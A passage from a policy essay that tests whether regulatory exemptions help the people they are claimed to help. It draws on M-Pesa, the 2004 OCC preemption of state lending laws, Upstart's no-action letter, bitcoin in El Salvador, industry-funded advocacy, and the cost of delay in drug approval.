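Zoox's exemption does little for blind riders because the third premise, that the rule keeps the benefit from them, is mostly false in their case. People often go without a service because it costs too much, they distrust it, or they have no money to put through it, and relaxing a rule doesn't remove those obstacles.

Finance is a good test of the premise because companies and governments have often said that lighter rules would bring banking or credit to poor people, and surveys and loan records show what happened afterwards.

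### How M-Pesa started without a banking licence

In 2006 only 19 percent of Kenyans had a bank account, and the country had 1.5 bank branches for every 100,000 people, according to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010). Nearly 30 percent of Kenyans had a mobile phone. People who worked in the cities sent cash home with a friend or a bus driver, though it might not arrive.

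Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, proposed a service called M-Pesa. A customer hands cash to a shopkeeper who acts as an agent, and the amount appears as a balance on her phone. She sends it by text message to her mother, who collects the cash from an agent near her village. With a British aid grant, Safaricom's part-owner Vodafone had first designed the system for handing out and repaying small loans. Customers in the pilot were more interested in sending money, so the company changed the product.

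Only a licensed bank could take deposits in Kenya, and banks were not allowed to use shopkeepers as agents. In January 2007 the central bank's lawyers concluded that Safaricom's M-Pesa was not banking, because customers could withdraw their money at any time, Safaricom would not lend it, and nobody would earn interest on it. The money sat in a trust account at an ordinary bank, where Safaricom could not spend it.

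The central bank had no clear authority over money transfers by companies that were not banks. At first it was content to leave M-Pesa alone, but Safaricom wanted a firmer assurance. In February 2007 the bank issued a "letter of no objection", on condition that the company protect customers from fraud and loss, guard against money laundering, keep records for regulators and obey existing law. M-Pesa opened the next month. Customers could move at most 50,000 shillings a day, about $650 at the time.

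Banks complained of a double standard, with some justification, since Safaricom could now do through shopkeepers what the law forbade banks to do. But a banking licence exists largely to protect depositors from a bank that lends out their money and loses it, and the trust account dealt with that danger in another way. The security review was the weaker safeguard, because the central bank relied on one by Consult Hyperion, the firm that had built the software.

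M-Pesa had more than five million customers within two years, more than all Kenya's banks combined. At the end of 2008, under pressure from the banks, the finance minister ordered an audit. M-Pesa passed, and in 2014 the government turned the practices set out in its letters into formal regulations, according to Muthiora (2015), in *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya*, a report for the mobile industry's trade association. Muthiora also reports that the share of adults with access to formal financial services rose from 26.4 percent in 2006 to 66.7 percent in 2013. By 2024 it was 84.8 percent, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *2024 FinAccess Household Survey*.

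Some of that rise would have happened anyway as phones became cheaper and banks expanded. Still, 2.5 million people were using M-Pesa by May 2008, 15 months after the letter, and few cases support the third premise better.

### Did it make Kenyans less poor?

Access is only a means, and the best-known evidence on what it achieved comes from *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), by the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack. They surveyed Kenyan households five times between 2008 and 2014. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because people who sign up for a new service may already have been doing better. Instead, they compared households in the same area that had gained many new M-Pesa agents within a kilometre between 2008 and 2010 with those that had gained few.

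They estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, 2 percent of the country's total, out of extreme poverty, defined as living on less than $1.25 a day, and had led 185,000 women to make business or retail their main occupation, often in place of farming. The gains were greatest in households headed by women. Among these, households that gained six nearby agents had about 18.5 percent higher consumption per person than those that gained none, and their chance of extreme poverty was about 9 percentage points lower.

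The average result was weaker when Suri and Jack measured the change in each household's consumption since 2008. Only households headed by women had gained, and those headed by men had, if anything, lost a little.

Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere criticized the estimate in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development* (2019). They said that the study had no control group, that too many households had dropped out, and that agents set up in places that were already getting richer. They also said it ignored failed businesses, the customers whom new traders took from old ones, and the debts that Kenyans ran up once they could borrow by phone. They pointed out that the funders, FSD Kenya and the Gates Foundation, were leading promoters of financial technology.

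Some of these objections to Suri and Jack's study fail. It has a comparison group, the households that gained few mobile-money agents, though they weren't randomly assigned. Suri and Jack left out agents who opened after 2010, when companies may have been choosing richer places, and reported that earlier openings were unrelated to how well off households had been. They lost 35 percent of their households outside Nairobi, which is a lot, but the poverty results held when they restricted the analysis to villages where fewer had left. If a woman's shop failed, the survey would also record her lower consumption.

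The objection about customers taken from other traders is harder to answer. Suppose a woman with an M-Pesa agent on her corner opens a vegetable stall and takes half the trade of a stallholder who lives farther away. Her gain and his loss both widen the gap between the two households, so the study would measure a benefit twice the size of her gain, even though the two households together gained nothing. Nobody knows how common this was. The estimate of 194,000 is best read as evidence that M-Pesa helped some poor households, particularly those headed by women, though how many is quite uncertain.

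A later experiment in northern Uganda gave a much less favourable result. *The impact of mobile money on poor rural households* (VoxDev, 2023) describes how researchers working with the phone company Airtel randomly chose which of 658 village clusters would be offered mobile money agents. The offer did not lead people to use mobile money more, save more or receive more money from relatives. The average household received one transfer every 20 months.

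Airtel's contractor placed an agent in only 35 percent of the chosen clusters, which would have diluted any effect. But when people were asked why they didn't use mobile money, 44 percent said they did not have enough money, and 27 percent said they made no financial transactions. Only 28 percent of these households owned a phone, compared with 69 percent in Suri and Jack's earlier Kenyan research, and far fewer had relatives who sent them cash. Use did rise in Mozambique, where researchers combined new agents with demonstrations and payments for opening accounts. J-PAL's *Digital financial services to improve formalized access and inclusion*, a review of such experiments, adds that violence kept people from using mobile money in Afghanistan.

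About one Kenyan adult in ten still used no financial service in 2024, mainly because they had no phone or identity card. Those who do use financial services are not necessarily doing well. Mwakilishi's *Only Two in Ten Kenyan Adults Meet Financial Health Standard, Survey Shows* (2025) reports that the share of adults who met at least six of nine tests of financial health, such as being able to cope with an emergency, fell from 39.4 percent in 2016 to 18.3 percent in 2024. A pandemic and a severe drought occurred in that period, so the fall is weak evidence about M-Pesa itself. The Central Bank of Kenya also found that 16.6 percent of borrowers had repaid nothing on a loan, up from 10.7 percent in 2021, and some of those loans exist because M-Pesa made it easy to borrow. The 2007 permission was for sending money, which is also where the evidence of benefit is strongest.

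### The 2004 preemption of state lending laws

American mortgage lending is a case where the rule really was an obstacle. North Carolina passed the first state law against predatory lending in 1999, and many other states followed. Predatory loans are those with terms likely to make borrowers lose their homes. The laws restricted features such as prepayment penalties, which are charges for paying off a loan early, and balloon payments, which are large sums due at the end.

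In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that most state laws on mortgage terms would no longer apply to those banks or their subsidiaries. Its head, John D. Hawke Jr., said that the growing number of state laws raised costs, which banks would have to absorb, pass on to customers or avoid by "dropping products and reducing the availability of credit". The OCC's *Special Interest—On Preemption and Visitorial Powers* (2004) makes this argument about bank customers in general. But the state laws mostly covered expensive loans to people with weak credit, so poorer borrowers had the most to lose if banks withdrew. Lenders who opposed the laws regularly said so.

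In place of the state laws, the OCC banned consumer loans that relied mainly on what the lender could get by seizing the home, and it reminded banks that federal law prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. Hawke said there was "scant evidence" that regulated banks engaged in predatory lending.

Di Maggio and Kermani (2016), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, estimated that the preemption raised annual lending by 11 percent between 2004 and 2006. House prices grew faster, and local businesses such as shops and restaurants hired more people. Anyone who checked the OCC's claim in 2006 would have concluded that Hawke was right, especially since fewer borrowers were falling behind on their payments.

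Then house prices fell. A borrower who cannot keep up with her payments can sell the house or refinance while its price is rising, but not once she owes more than it is worth. Di Maggio and Kermani found that the extra credit reduced late payments during the boom and increased them in the bust.

Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, compared loan defaults across lenders, using records of many riskier mortgages sold to investors. Because lending standards were slipping everywhere in those years, the researchers also compared states that had strong lending laws with states that did not. The preemption could make a difference only where there was a law to override. In the states with strong laws, national banks made more loans with risky features after 2004, and their loans became more likely to default. Among refinancing loans, defaults often rose more at national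 banks than at independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey the state laws.

The same researchers report that in the states with these laws, lenders exempt from them made 16 percent of high-cost loans in 2004 and 46 percent in 2007. By then, the exemption covered almost half the market that the laws had been written for.

The effects spread to lenders who had no exemption. Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2016), in *Partial Deregulation and Competition*, found that national banks made many more loans with prepayment penalties once state law no longer stopped them. In counties where those banks were strong, their competitors responded with other risky features that the state laws did not restrict, such as an initial period of interest-only payments.

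This evidence shows that preemption made matters worse for people with weak credit in states that had tried to protect them, but not that it caused the financial crisis. The OCC argued afterwards that lenders outside its supervision had made most of the subprime loans, and house prices also collapsed in states that had never had strong laws. The third premise was true here, since the laws had been keeping credit from borrowers, but some of that credit was in loans they could not repay. The first premise was at fault, because lenders had treated the quantity of credit as if it were the benefit.

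Ding and colleagues concluded that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. In 2010 Congress narrowed the OCC's power to override state law and required mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay. Supporters of preempting state AI laws have since revived the argument for a single national rule.

### Upstart and the no-action letter

Upstart, a California company, supplies banks with a machine-learning model for deciding who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. Traditional lenders rely heavily on credit scores, which penalise people who have borrowed little. Upstart's model adds information such as the applicant's education and job history. The company said this would bring cheaper credit to people whom ordinary scoring undervalues.

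The legal worry was discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, and other characteristics, and regulators at the time held that a lender could break the law unintentionally if its method excluded one group more than necessary. Considering applicants' education is an obvious risk because the colleges Americans attend differ so much by race.

In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart. Such a letter is a regulator's temporary, conditional promise not to enforce a law. CFPB staff said they had no present intention of recommending action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In return, Upstart agreed to send the CFPB data on whom it approved and at what price. Upstart still had to obey the law, and a rejected applicant could still sue.

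The CFPB published the first results in August 2019. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model would have, and the average interest rate on its approved loans was 16 percent lower. Approvals rose for every racial and ethnic group tested, rose by 13 percent among people earning less than $50,000 a year, and roughly doubled among applicants with middling credit scores of 620 to 660.

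Upstart did these calculations itself, and the "traditional model" was a hypothetical lender that used standard credit data and no machine learning. A real applicant who was rejected could try a credit union or another online lender. The figures are good evidence that the extra data help predict repayment, but weaker evidence of how many borrowers would otherwise have gone without a loan. *Invisible Primes*, a 2022 working paper by Di Maggio and two other economists, used data from a major online lending platform. It found that the biggest gains went to people who had low credit scores and short credit histories but were likely to repay, though it relied on a similar hypothetical comparison.

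In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, applied for Upstart loans using invented applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid almost $3,500 more on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the test, which covered very few profiles. But that December Upstart, the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would monitor Upstart's model for fairness.

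Relman Colfax found that the model approved Black applicants at a substantially lower rate than white applicants. The gap alone doesn't prove illegal discrimination, since the groups differ in income and debt, which affect repayment. The legal question is whether another workable model would narrow the gap. Relman Colfax built alternatives and thought one of them would, with a small loss of accuracy. Upstart disagreed that the loss was small enough. In its final report, in March 2024, Relman Colfax said that the two sides had reached an impasse over how much accuracy a lender must be willing to give up.

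So Upstart may well have approved more Black applicants than a traditional model would have, but fewer than a fairer version of its own model could have. Weighing the claimed benefit requires both the CFPB's 2019 figures, which bear on the first comparison, and the monitor's findings, which bear on the second.

The CFPB renewed the letter in November 2020 for three years. In the spring of 2022, Upstart told the agency that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables to the model. The CFPB said it would need time to review them. Upstart asked to be released from the letter so it could make the changes without waiting, and the CFPB ended the letter that June. In September the agency withdrew its policy on no-action letters.

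Upstart had been arranging loans since 2014, three years before it received the letter, and it continued after the letter ended. Lending through its model fell by more than half in 2023, but that was because interest rates had risen and investors no longer wanted to buy the loans. The letter may have reassured cautious banks in the early years, which would be a real but modest benefit. By 2022 the company evidently thought being able to change its model quickly was worth more than the regulator's promise. Any benefit the model brought to poorer borrowers came mostly without relief from any rule.

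### Cryptocurrency and people without bank accounts

Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin are digital money that people can hold and send without a bank. Because anyone with a phone can use them, supporters have long argued that they would serve people banks ignore, and have asked governments for lighter rules partly for that reason.

In September 2022 the US Treasury reported to the president that the claimed gains in financial inclusion from crypto-assets had largely not appeared. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) found in its 2023 national household survey, published in November 2024, that 1.2 percent of households without a bank account had owned or used cryptocurrency in the previous year, compared with 4.8 percent of all households. Most of the households that had cryptocurrency were holding it as an investment.

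The Federal Reserve's survey for 2021 gives the industry somewhat more support. Very few adults used cryptocurrency to pay for things or send money, but 13 percent of those who did had no bank account, compared with 6 percent of adults who didn't use cryptocurrency at all. A small group of poorer Americans apparently used it as its supporters had described.

No American rule had stopped the others. Anyone could buy bitcoin with cash at tens of thousands of machines in shops and petrol stations, though often for a fee of 10 percent or more. When the FDIC asks households why they have no bank account, the most common answer is that they cannot keep the minimum balance, and many say they don't trust banks. Bitcoin does little to solve either problem, because it can lose half its value in a year.

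El Salvador ran a much bolder test in September 2021, when it became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender, alongside the US dollar, which it had used since 2001. President Nayib Bukele said that 70 percent of Salvadorans had no bank account and that the country would save about $400 million a year in fees on remittances from relatives abroad. Salvadorans then received about $6 billion a year in remittances, so his estimate assumed fees of nearly 7 percent. Sending money there from the United States usually cost less.

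El Salvador's government removed every legal obstacle to using bitcoin, then went much further by requiring businesses to accept it if they had the technology to do so. It also released an app with no fees, the Chivo wallet, and gave $30 in bitcoin to everyone who signed up, in a country where many people earned less than $15 a day.

Three economists, Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten, surveyed a representative sample of 1,800 households face to face in February 2022. More than half of adults had downloaded Chivo, and most of those had stopped using it after spending the $30. Almost nobody was still downloading it in 2022. The people who did use bitcoin were mainly young, educated men who already had bank accounts. Those who didn't said they preferred cash or did not trust the system.

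Later figures were no better. In annual polls by the Central American University in San Salvador, the share of people who said they had used bitcoin during the year fell from about a quarter in 2022 to 8 percent in 2024. According to the central bank, less than 2 percent of remittances came through cryptocurrency wallets in 2022, and about 1 percent in 2023. In January 2025, after agreeing to a $1.4 billion loan with the International Monetary Fund, El Salvador changed the law so that businesses no longer have to accept bitcoin.

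Chivo had technical failures and cases of identity theft in its first weeks, and a better app might have kept more users. But most Salvadorans still preferred cash dollars, even after the government had removed the legal barriers and the fees and covered the cost of trying the app.

### The industry's reply

People in the industry now mostly reply that bitcoin was the wrong test. They point to stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth one dollar because the issuer holds dollars or government bonds in reserve. Stablecoins avoid the swings in value that made bitcoin useless for paying rent. They would add little in El Salvador, where people already use dollars. They could be far more useful in Argentina, where prices more than tripled in 2023, or in Nigeria, where people have often struggled to get dollars from a bank.

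The second part of the reply concerns remittances. The World Bank puts the average cost of sending $200 across a border at about 6.5 percent, or $13, while moving a stablecoin can cost a few cents. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements reported in 2025 that more stablecoins flowed between pairs of countries where ordinary remittances were expensive, as one would expect if migrants were using them to avoid fees.

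This argument is better than the one about bitcoin, and the demand for dollars is clearly real, but there is still little evidence about poor people in particular. Records of token transfers don't show whether the sender is a cleaner or a trading firm, and accounts from individual users, such as those collected by the investment firm Paradigm, don't show how common their experience is. The fee of a few cents also leaves out the cost of getting money into and out of tokens. A mother in a village has to turn the tokens into cash that the local shop will take, and whoever does that for her will charge for it.

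Rules do matter here, because regulators in some countries have stopped banks from dealing with crypto companies, which makes it harder to exchange tokens for ordinary money. In July 2025 the United States passed a law that lets companies issue stablecoins if they keep full reserves and publish what they hold. This resembles the Kenyan arrangement, which let a company without a banking licence hold people's money provided it did not lend it out. If the reply is right, crypto use among households without bank accounts should rise in the FDIC's later surveys.

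### Why the rule mattered in Kenya

Before M-Pesa existed, Kenyans were already sending money home, paying bus fares and fees and losing some cash to theft. They had phones or knew someone who did, but they lacked a nearby place to hand over cash safely, partly because the law kept banks from using village shops. They gained such a place when the central bank let Safaricom use those shops. When Airtel provided similar places in northern Uganda, it had no effect because people there also lacked money and phones.

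The central bank dropped the licence but kept the protection that the licence was for, since customers' money stayed in trust. The OCC removed detailed limits on loan terms and left banks with a ban on the most extreme kind of loan. Its announcement contained no plan to count how many of the extra borrowers kept their homes.

A regulator can often learn in advance whether a rule is the obstacle. Upstart had been lending for three years when it received its letter, a strong sign that it could lend without one. Americans without bank accounts had been telling the FDIC for years that they were short of money. In Kenya, the central bank's first national survey of financial access, published in June 2006, found that 38 percent of people used no financial service, formal or informal. Safaricom approached the central bank about M-Pesa two months later.

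## Who speaks for the people who would benefit

Kenya's central bank surveyed the public about their finances before it let Safaricom launch M-Pesa. Regulators deciding on an exemption rarely do anything similar. They hear from whoever writes a letter or comes to the hearing, and the company that wants the exemption may have found, briefed or funded some of those people. Someone who had the company's help can still accurately describe the needs of the people the exemption is meant to help, so officials need a way to judge how much weight to give the testimony.

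### Does one person's story change minds?

Campaigners like to present a single named person because people tend to do more for one specific person than for many people with the same problem. Psychologists call this the *identifiable-victim effect*. In 1987 Americans sent more than $700,000 to help "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well in Texas.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, used real money to test whether people give more to a specific victim. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and description of one little girl, and others gave facts about hunger in Africa. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about the girl and $1.17 after reading the facts. A second set of participants first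 read a note explaining that people respond more strongly to specific victims. They gave $1.36 for the girl and $1.26 for the facts, so the note reduced donations for the girl and barely changed donations for the facts.

The researchers thought that a specific person triggers a quick emotional response, while numbers lead people to calculate, which stirs little sympathy. Proportion may matter too. Saving the one child in the photograph solves the whole problem the donor sees, but the same $5 does little to relieve a famine.

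Later researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, noted that the girl's letter also had a picture, told a story and explained how the money would help, while the other letter was a list of bullet points. In their two experiments, with about 2,000 people, appeals about one person did no better than appeals about many. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, ran five studies with 7,996 people and found that identifying the victim changed how people felt but not how much they gave. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2006 work, and it failed.

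Exemptions are policy decisions, and a story about one person may reduce support for a policy. Hart and colleagues describe earlier research in which Americans supported welfare more after seeing statistics about poverty than after seeing a report on one poor person. Such a report may lead people to blame that person for being poor.

Officials therefore shouldn't assume that moving testimony decides the outcome. Dozens of patients and relatives spoke for eteplirsen, the Duchenne drug, and the FDA's advisers still narrowly voted against it. But the experiments tested whether strangers would give a few dollars, which is very different from refusing a dying man to his face. They also left out the most useful thing witnesses can do, telling officials something they don't know, such as how often drivers turn away a guide dog.

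When the victims of a bad product or a needless delay can't be identified, no one testifies for them, and an official who listens only to those who testify will overlook them.

Language models may favour a single identified victim more strongly than people do. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, asked 16 models to act as evaluators for a charity and divide a $5 budget. Over nearly 52,000 trials, their average preference for an identified victim was about twice the small preference that an earlier review had found in people. The models varied a lot, and some of those built for reasoning favoured the group described only by statistics. Telling a model to think step by step nearly tripled the effect, and only an instruction to reason about the greatest total good reliably removed it. An agency that uses a model to sort or summarise public comments should check whether it gives extra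 weight to comments that tell a personal story.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 paper by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes how a moral argument and a commercial interest can support the same rule. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for the White House. He had expected companies to welcome his attacks on costly rules, but some feared he would succeed.

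His explanation is named after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they shut down competitors for a day. Regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer. The two groups never have to meet, and the Baptists may be entirely sincere.

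The same alliance can form against a rule. Yandle listed several reasons a company might stop wanting a regulation that used to suit it, including changes in technology. A company whose car has no steering wheel wants relief from standards written for human drivers, and a blind person wants to ride in it. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later paper, applied the theory to a period of deregulation and found the alliance under every kind of administration, though the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly from one to another.

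The Baptists get their benefit as soon as the bars close, because the law itself delivers it. When a company is exempted from a safety rule, only the company gets what it wanted that day. The blind passenger has given her support in advance for a service that the company controls.

Opponents of an exemption can form the same kind of alliance. A drivers' union that wants to protect jobs and a road-safety group that wants fewer deaths may both ask officials to keep the rule. Their alliance doesn't make either of them wrong. Yandle's theory helps explain why a rule survives or falls, but officials still have to find out whether Sunday closing reduces drunkenness.

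### What happens after a company donates

Money sometimes passes between the two sides, though the theory doesn't require it. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) studies how often such gifts coincide with a change in what charities tell federal regulators. American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before making it final. The paper matches comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of gifts from foundations linked to large companies, to see whether charities behaved differently around the time of a gift.

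Charities were more likely to comment on the same rule as a company that had recently given them money. In any given year, the chance that a particular company and a particular charity both commented on the same rule was about 0.175 percent. When the company had given the charity money that year or the year before, the chance was 76 percent higher. This estimate compares each pair with itself in other years, and with stricter controls the increase was 46 percent. The practice is common enough to matter, because for about a tenth of the average company's comments, a charity it had recently supported also commented on the same rule.

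The charity's comment also became slightly more like the company's after a gift, by about 6 percent of a standard deviation, although the evidence for that is weaker. The researchers then found that when a recently funded charity had also commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to the company's comment, by 16 percent of a standard deviation. Among agencies that usually name commenters, the company's name came up about 33 percent more often. These results show that the company got more attention, but not that it got the rule it wanted.

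In one example from Bertrand and colleagues, Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve access to credit for poor and minority families. The next year both commented on a rule that would have made lenders keep part of the risk on many home loans, and both wanted regulators to exempt more loans. The Institute objected that a 20 percent down payment would keep a generation of first-time buyers from owning homes. Bertrand and colleagues say they do not mean to accuse either of deception. The Institute's position followed from its purpose, and it might well have written the same letter without the gift.

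Any company can reply that it gives to groups that already agree with it, and that a gift may only pay for the staff time a small charity needs to say what it has always thought. The study addresses part of this. It compares the same company and charity over time, so a lasting agreement between them can't explain the result. In the strictest version of the test, gifts made the year after a comment were not linked to it, although they probably would be if the two organisations merely shared an interest.

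The researchers can't rule out that a company notices a charity already agrees with it about a forthcoming rule and donates just then. Because the gifts weren't assigned at random, the data cannot show whether they changed a charity's opinion or amplified one it already held. The researchers argue that even an amplified opinion can mislead a regulator, who sees a charity and a bank agreeing and assumes they reached their views independently. Chicago Booth, the business school where Bertrand teaches, reports that she and her co-authors consider such grants "virtually undetectable" by civil servants without detailed data.

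The documentary evidence is clearer in a few cases. Bertrand and colleagues report that the Florida conference of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 it filed comments supporting the company's position against rooftop solar power and energy-efficiency goals, using language from the company's lobbying materials. The state commission cited those comments and reduced the efficiency goals by 90 percent. The NAACP's national office later published a paper warning local chapters about such offers. The gay rights group GLAAD endorsed AT&T's proposed purchase of T-Mobile, and its president and six board members resigned after the press reported that it had taken AT&T money.

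Most corporate giving probably isn't politically motivated. An earlier study that used different methods, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimated that 6.3 percent of it may be. That amount is still about two and a half times what companies' political action committees gave to candidates.

### How many patient groups take industry money

Patient groups are likely to have such ties, since the companies developing drugs for a disease are often among the few organisations with money and an interest in it. A 2017 study by McCoy and colleagues in the New England Journal of Medicine covered 104 of the largest American patient groups, each with revenue of at least $7.5 million a year. At least 83 percent took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and more than a third had a current or former industry executive on the board.

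Smaller patient groups were less likely than large ones to take industry money. Rose and colleagues surveyed American patient groups of many sizes in JAMA Internal Medicine, and about two-thirds of those that answered reported industry funding. For most it was a minor part of their income, though about one in eight got more than half from industry. About 8 percent said they had felt pressure to bring their positions into line with a donor's interests. Groups may be reluctant to admit that, even to themselves, so the true share could be higher.

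Company funding of patient groups is so common that a regulator learns little from knowing that a group takes it. A group that gets 3 percent of its budget from twenty competing companies has little reason to favour any of them. A group that gets most of its budget from the company whose drug is under review will find it much harder to say that the drug doesn't work, even though its members' illness and wish for a treatment are just as real.

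### Stories that a company or trade group selects

A company can also collect the testimony itself. In 2025 Paradigm, which invests in cryptocurrency companies, interviewed 11 people with little or no access to banks and published some of their accounts. Paradigm's *Bridging the Gap* presents crypto as a lifeline for "America's underbanked", although only six of the 11 lived in the United States. A 28-year-old immigrant from West Africa, under the pseudonym London, said he used crypto to send money within minutes for his grandmother's emergency care after ordinary transfers proved too slow. A graphics and social media worker said that crypto let his foreign clients pay him without a three-day wait.

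There is no reason to doubt these accounts, and a legislator who has never sent money to a sick relative abroad could learn from them. But few American households without a bank account use crypto, while the interviews are full of people who use it and like it. Somebody who tried it once, lost her savings to a scam and went back to cash would have given a different account. In its note on methods, Paradigm reports the interviewees' politics, race and countries, but not how it found them.

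The interviews also don't support Paradigm's call for Congress to pass a bill on how crypto markets operate. The people it quotes were already using crypto under the existing rules, and none of them mentions the bill. A clearer law might make their transfers cheaper or safer, as Paradigm argues, but their stories don't show that it would.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, used several kinds of support to attack a 2024 California bill that would have let cities ban driverless cars from their streets. It gave the bill a mock award for harming vulnerable communities. It cited the National Federation of the Blind, which has argued that blind people will be among the greatest beneficiaries of driverless cars, and pointed out that disabled residents had come to hearings to say the same. For minority communities, it cited its own report, which argued that driverless cars could improve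 access to groceries, jobs and health care and reduce traffic deaths.

The first of these comes from the people concerned, through an organisation they belong to. The second is one author's argument about what other people would gain. The group quoted no residents who had asked for it and didn't mention wheelchair users who can't board the cars. The bill was about who decides, and someone who wants driverless taxis in her city may also want the city to have a say over them.

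Critics of driverless cars are also selective about whose views they include. The Center for Auto Safety's *Self Driving Car Fan Fiction* complains that lobbyists use the promise of future benefits to disabled people to promote laws that would harm consumers. The engineer Philip Koopman, in *The Greenwashing of Robotaxis*, doubts that the cars will do more for disabled people than ride-hailing did. Both make reasonable points about the evidence, but disabled riders didn't choose either of them as a representative, and neither account quotes a blind person who is glad of the service.

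### Two answers from disabled people

Cecelia Black and Anna Zivarts wrote *Robotaxis Won't Get Us There* shortly after Cruise suspended its driverless taxis in 2023. Black is quadriplegic and uses a wheelchair, Zivarts has low vision and doesn't drive, and both worked on transport at Disability Rights Washington. They ask disabled people to stop letting companies use them to sell a future that doesn't serve them.

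Black attended the launch of Cruise's accessible vehicle, where executives and disabled leaders spoke about partnership. Cruise already had ordinary driverless cars on San Francisco streets, but it still couldn't say how it would secure a passenger's wheelchair. Zivarts had benefited from Uber and Lyft when investors were subsidising the fares. Then the average Uber fare in the United States rose 83 percent in three years, and rides became a rare luxury for many disabled people. They expect robotaxi companies to raise fares in the same way and to avoid poor and rural areas.

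Some of Black and Zivarts's objections would stand even if self-driving cars were cheap and accessible. If people can work or watch films on the way, they may accept longer commutes, and towns may spread out until anyone without a car is stranded. Black and Zivarts would rather have affordable housing near shops and frequent buses, which don't require new technology. But they also write, "We want this access," and they think this is why it is so hard to resist the promises companies make in exchange for disabled people's stories and support.

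Many blind people have heard the same promises and support the cars. Their interest began before any company sold driverless rides, so it did not come from the companies' marketing. In the 2000s the National Federation of the Blind challenged engineers to build a car that a blind person could drive, and a team at Virginia Tech took up the challenge. In January 2011 Mark Riccobono, who later became the Federation's president, drove one around the Daytona speedway in Florida, guided by vibrations in his gloves and seat.

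Someone with that history has good reason to resent being told that a company is using her. The remark implies that she hasn't noticed the company's motive, but she has probably dealt with more companies that wanted her photograph than her critic has. She may have decided that the bargain is worth it. The company gets a sympathetic witness, and she gets the attention of its engineers and perhaps a car without a driver who could refuse her dog. AIDS activists were also useful to drug companies, but the companies didn't invent the activists' demands.

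She can also object to the proposed alternative. Better buses would help her, but she may have been hearing about them for thirty years. Asking her to turn down a service she could use this year, because it might encourage sprawl or can't yet carry somebody else, makes her go without for the sake of other people's principles. Sighted people are rarely asked to do the same when they buy a car.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Black needs a ramp, which a blind supporter does not. Zivarts could ride in the cars but objects mainly to their possible cost and effects on towns and public transport. A blind commuter with a good salary may reasonably weigh those things differently. Each can speak with authority about her own life, but an official would be wrong to treat either as speaking for disabled people in general.

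### Questions for telling representation from borrowing

Officials can learn a lot by asking who chose the speaker. In 2012 Google released a video of Steve Mahan, a blind Californian, riding in its self-driving car. His enthusiasm was sincere, but Google picked him and was unlikely to pick someone who disliked the car. The American Council of the Blind chooses its own leaders, and a company can't replace them if they change their minds. An agency can also ask a random sample of blind people in the cities concerned what they want.

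An agency could ask every organisation that comments to disclose gifts from interested companies in the year of the comment and the year before, the period in which Bertrand and colleagues looked for gifts. It should ask opponents too, including any that a rival company or a union supports. A group's agreement with its donor should count for less as independent confirmation. But a gift doesn't make the comment false, and an agency that excluded every funded group would lose most of the large patient organisations.

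Identifying who was left out takes more effort because those people haven't written in. They include people who tried the product and gave it up, people who can't afford or access it, and people who bear the risk without using it. An agency can usually list these groups in an afternoon and call a few organisations that know them.

Finally, officials should check whether the group asked for this exemption or only for the benefit. The American Council of the Blind asked NHTSA to approve Zoox's application. Paradigm's interviewees described what they liked about crypto and asked Congress for nothing. The wider disability coalition backed access exemptions only for vehicles that also carry people in their wheelchairs, so a company that cited it in support of a taxi without a ramp would be claiming support the coalition did not give.

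## Is it worth the risk? The cost of delay in medicine, cars and advanced AI

The fourth premise is that the benefit is worth the added risk. Officials still have to decide whether this is true even if the benefit is real, will reach the people named, and depends on relaxing the rule. Researchers have formally modelled this decision for new drugs, driverless cars and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). All the models count the harm of waiting, and their results often support taking more risk than the usual rules allow.

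### How sure the FDA should be that a drug works

Chance can make a useless drug look good in a trial, or hide the effect of a drug that works. Regulators usually control the first mistake more tightly. A drug passes only if a useless one would do that well no more than 2.5 percent of the time, and this threshold is the same for pancreatic cancer as for a mild complaint.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) look for the trial size and approval threshold that would do patients the least expected harm overall. In their model, approving a useless drug exposes everyone with the disease to its side effects, and rejecting a good one leaves them all without a treatment. The trial also does some harm, because participants may take a useless drug and a larger trial makes everyone else wait longer for a good one.

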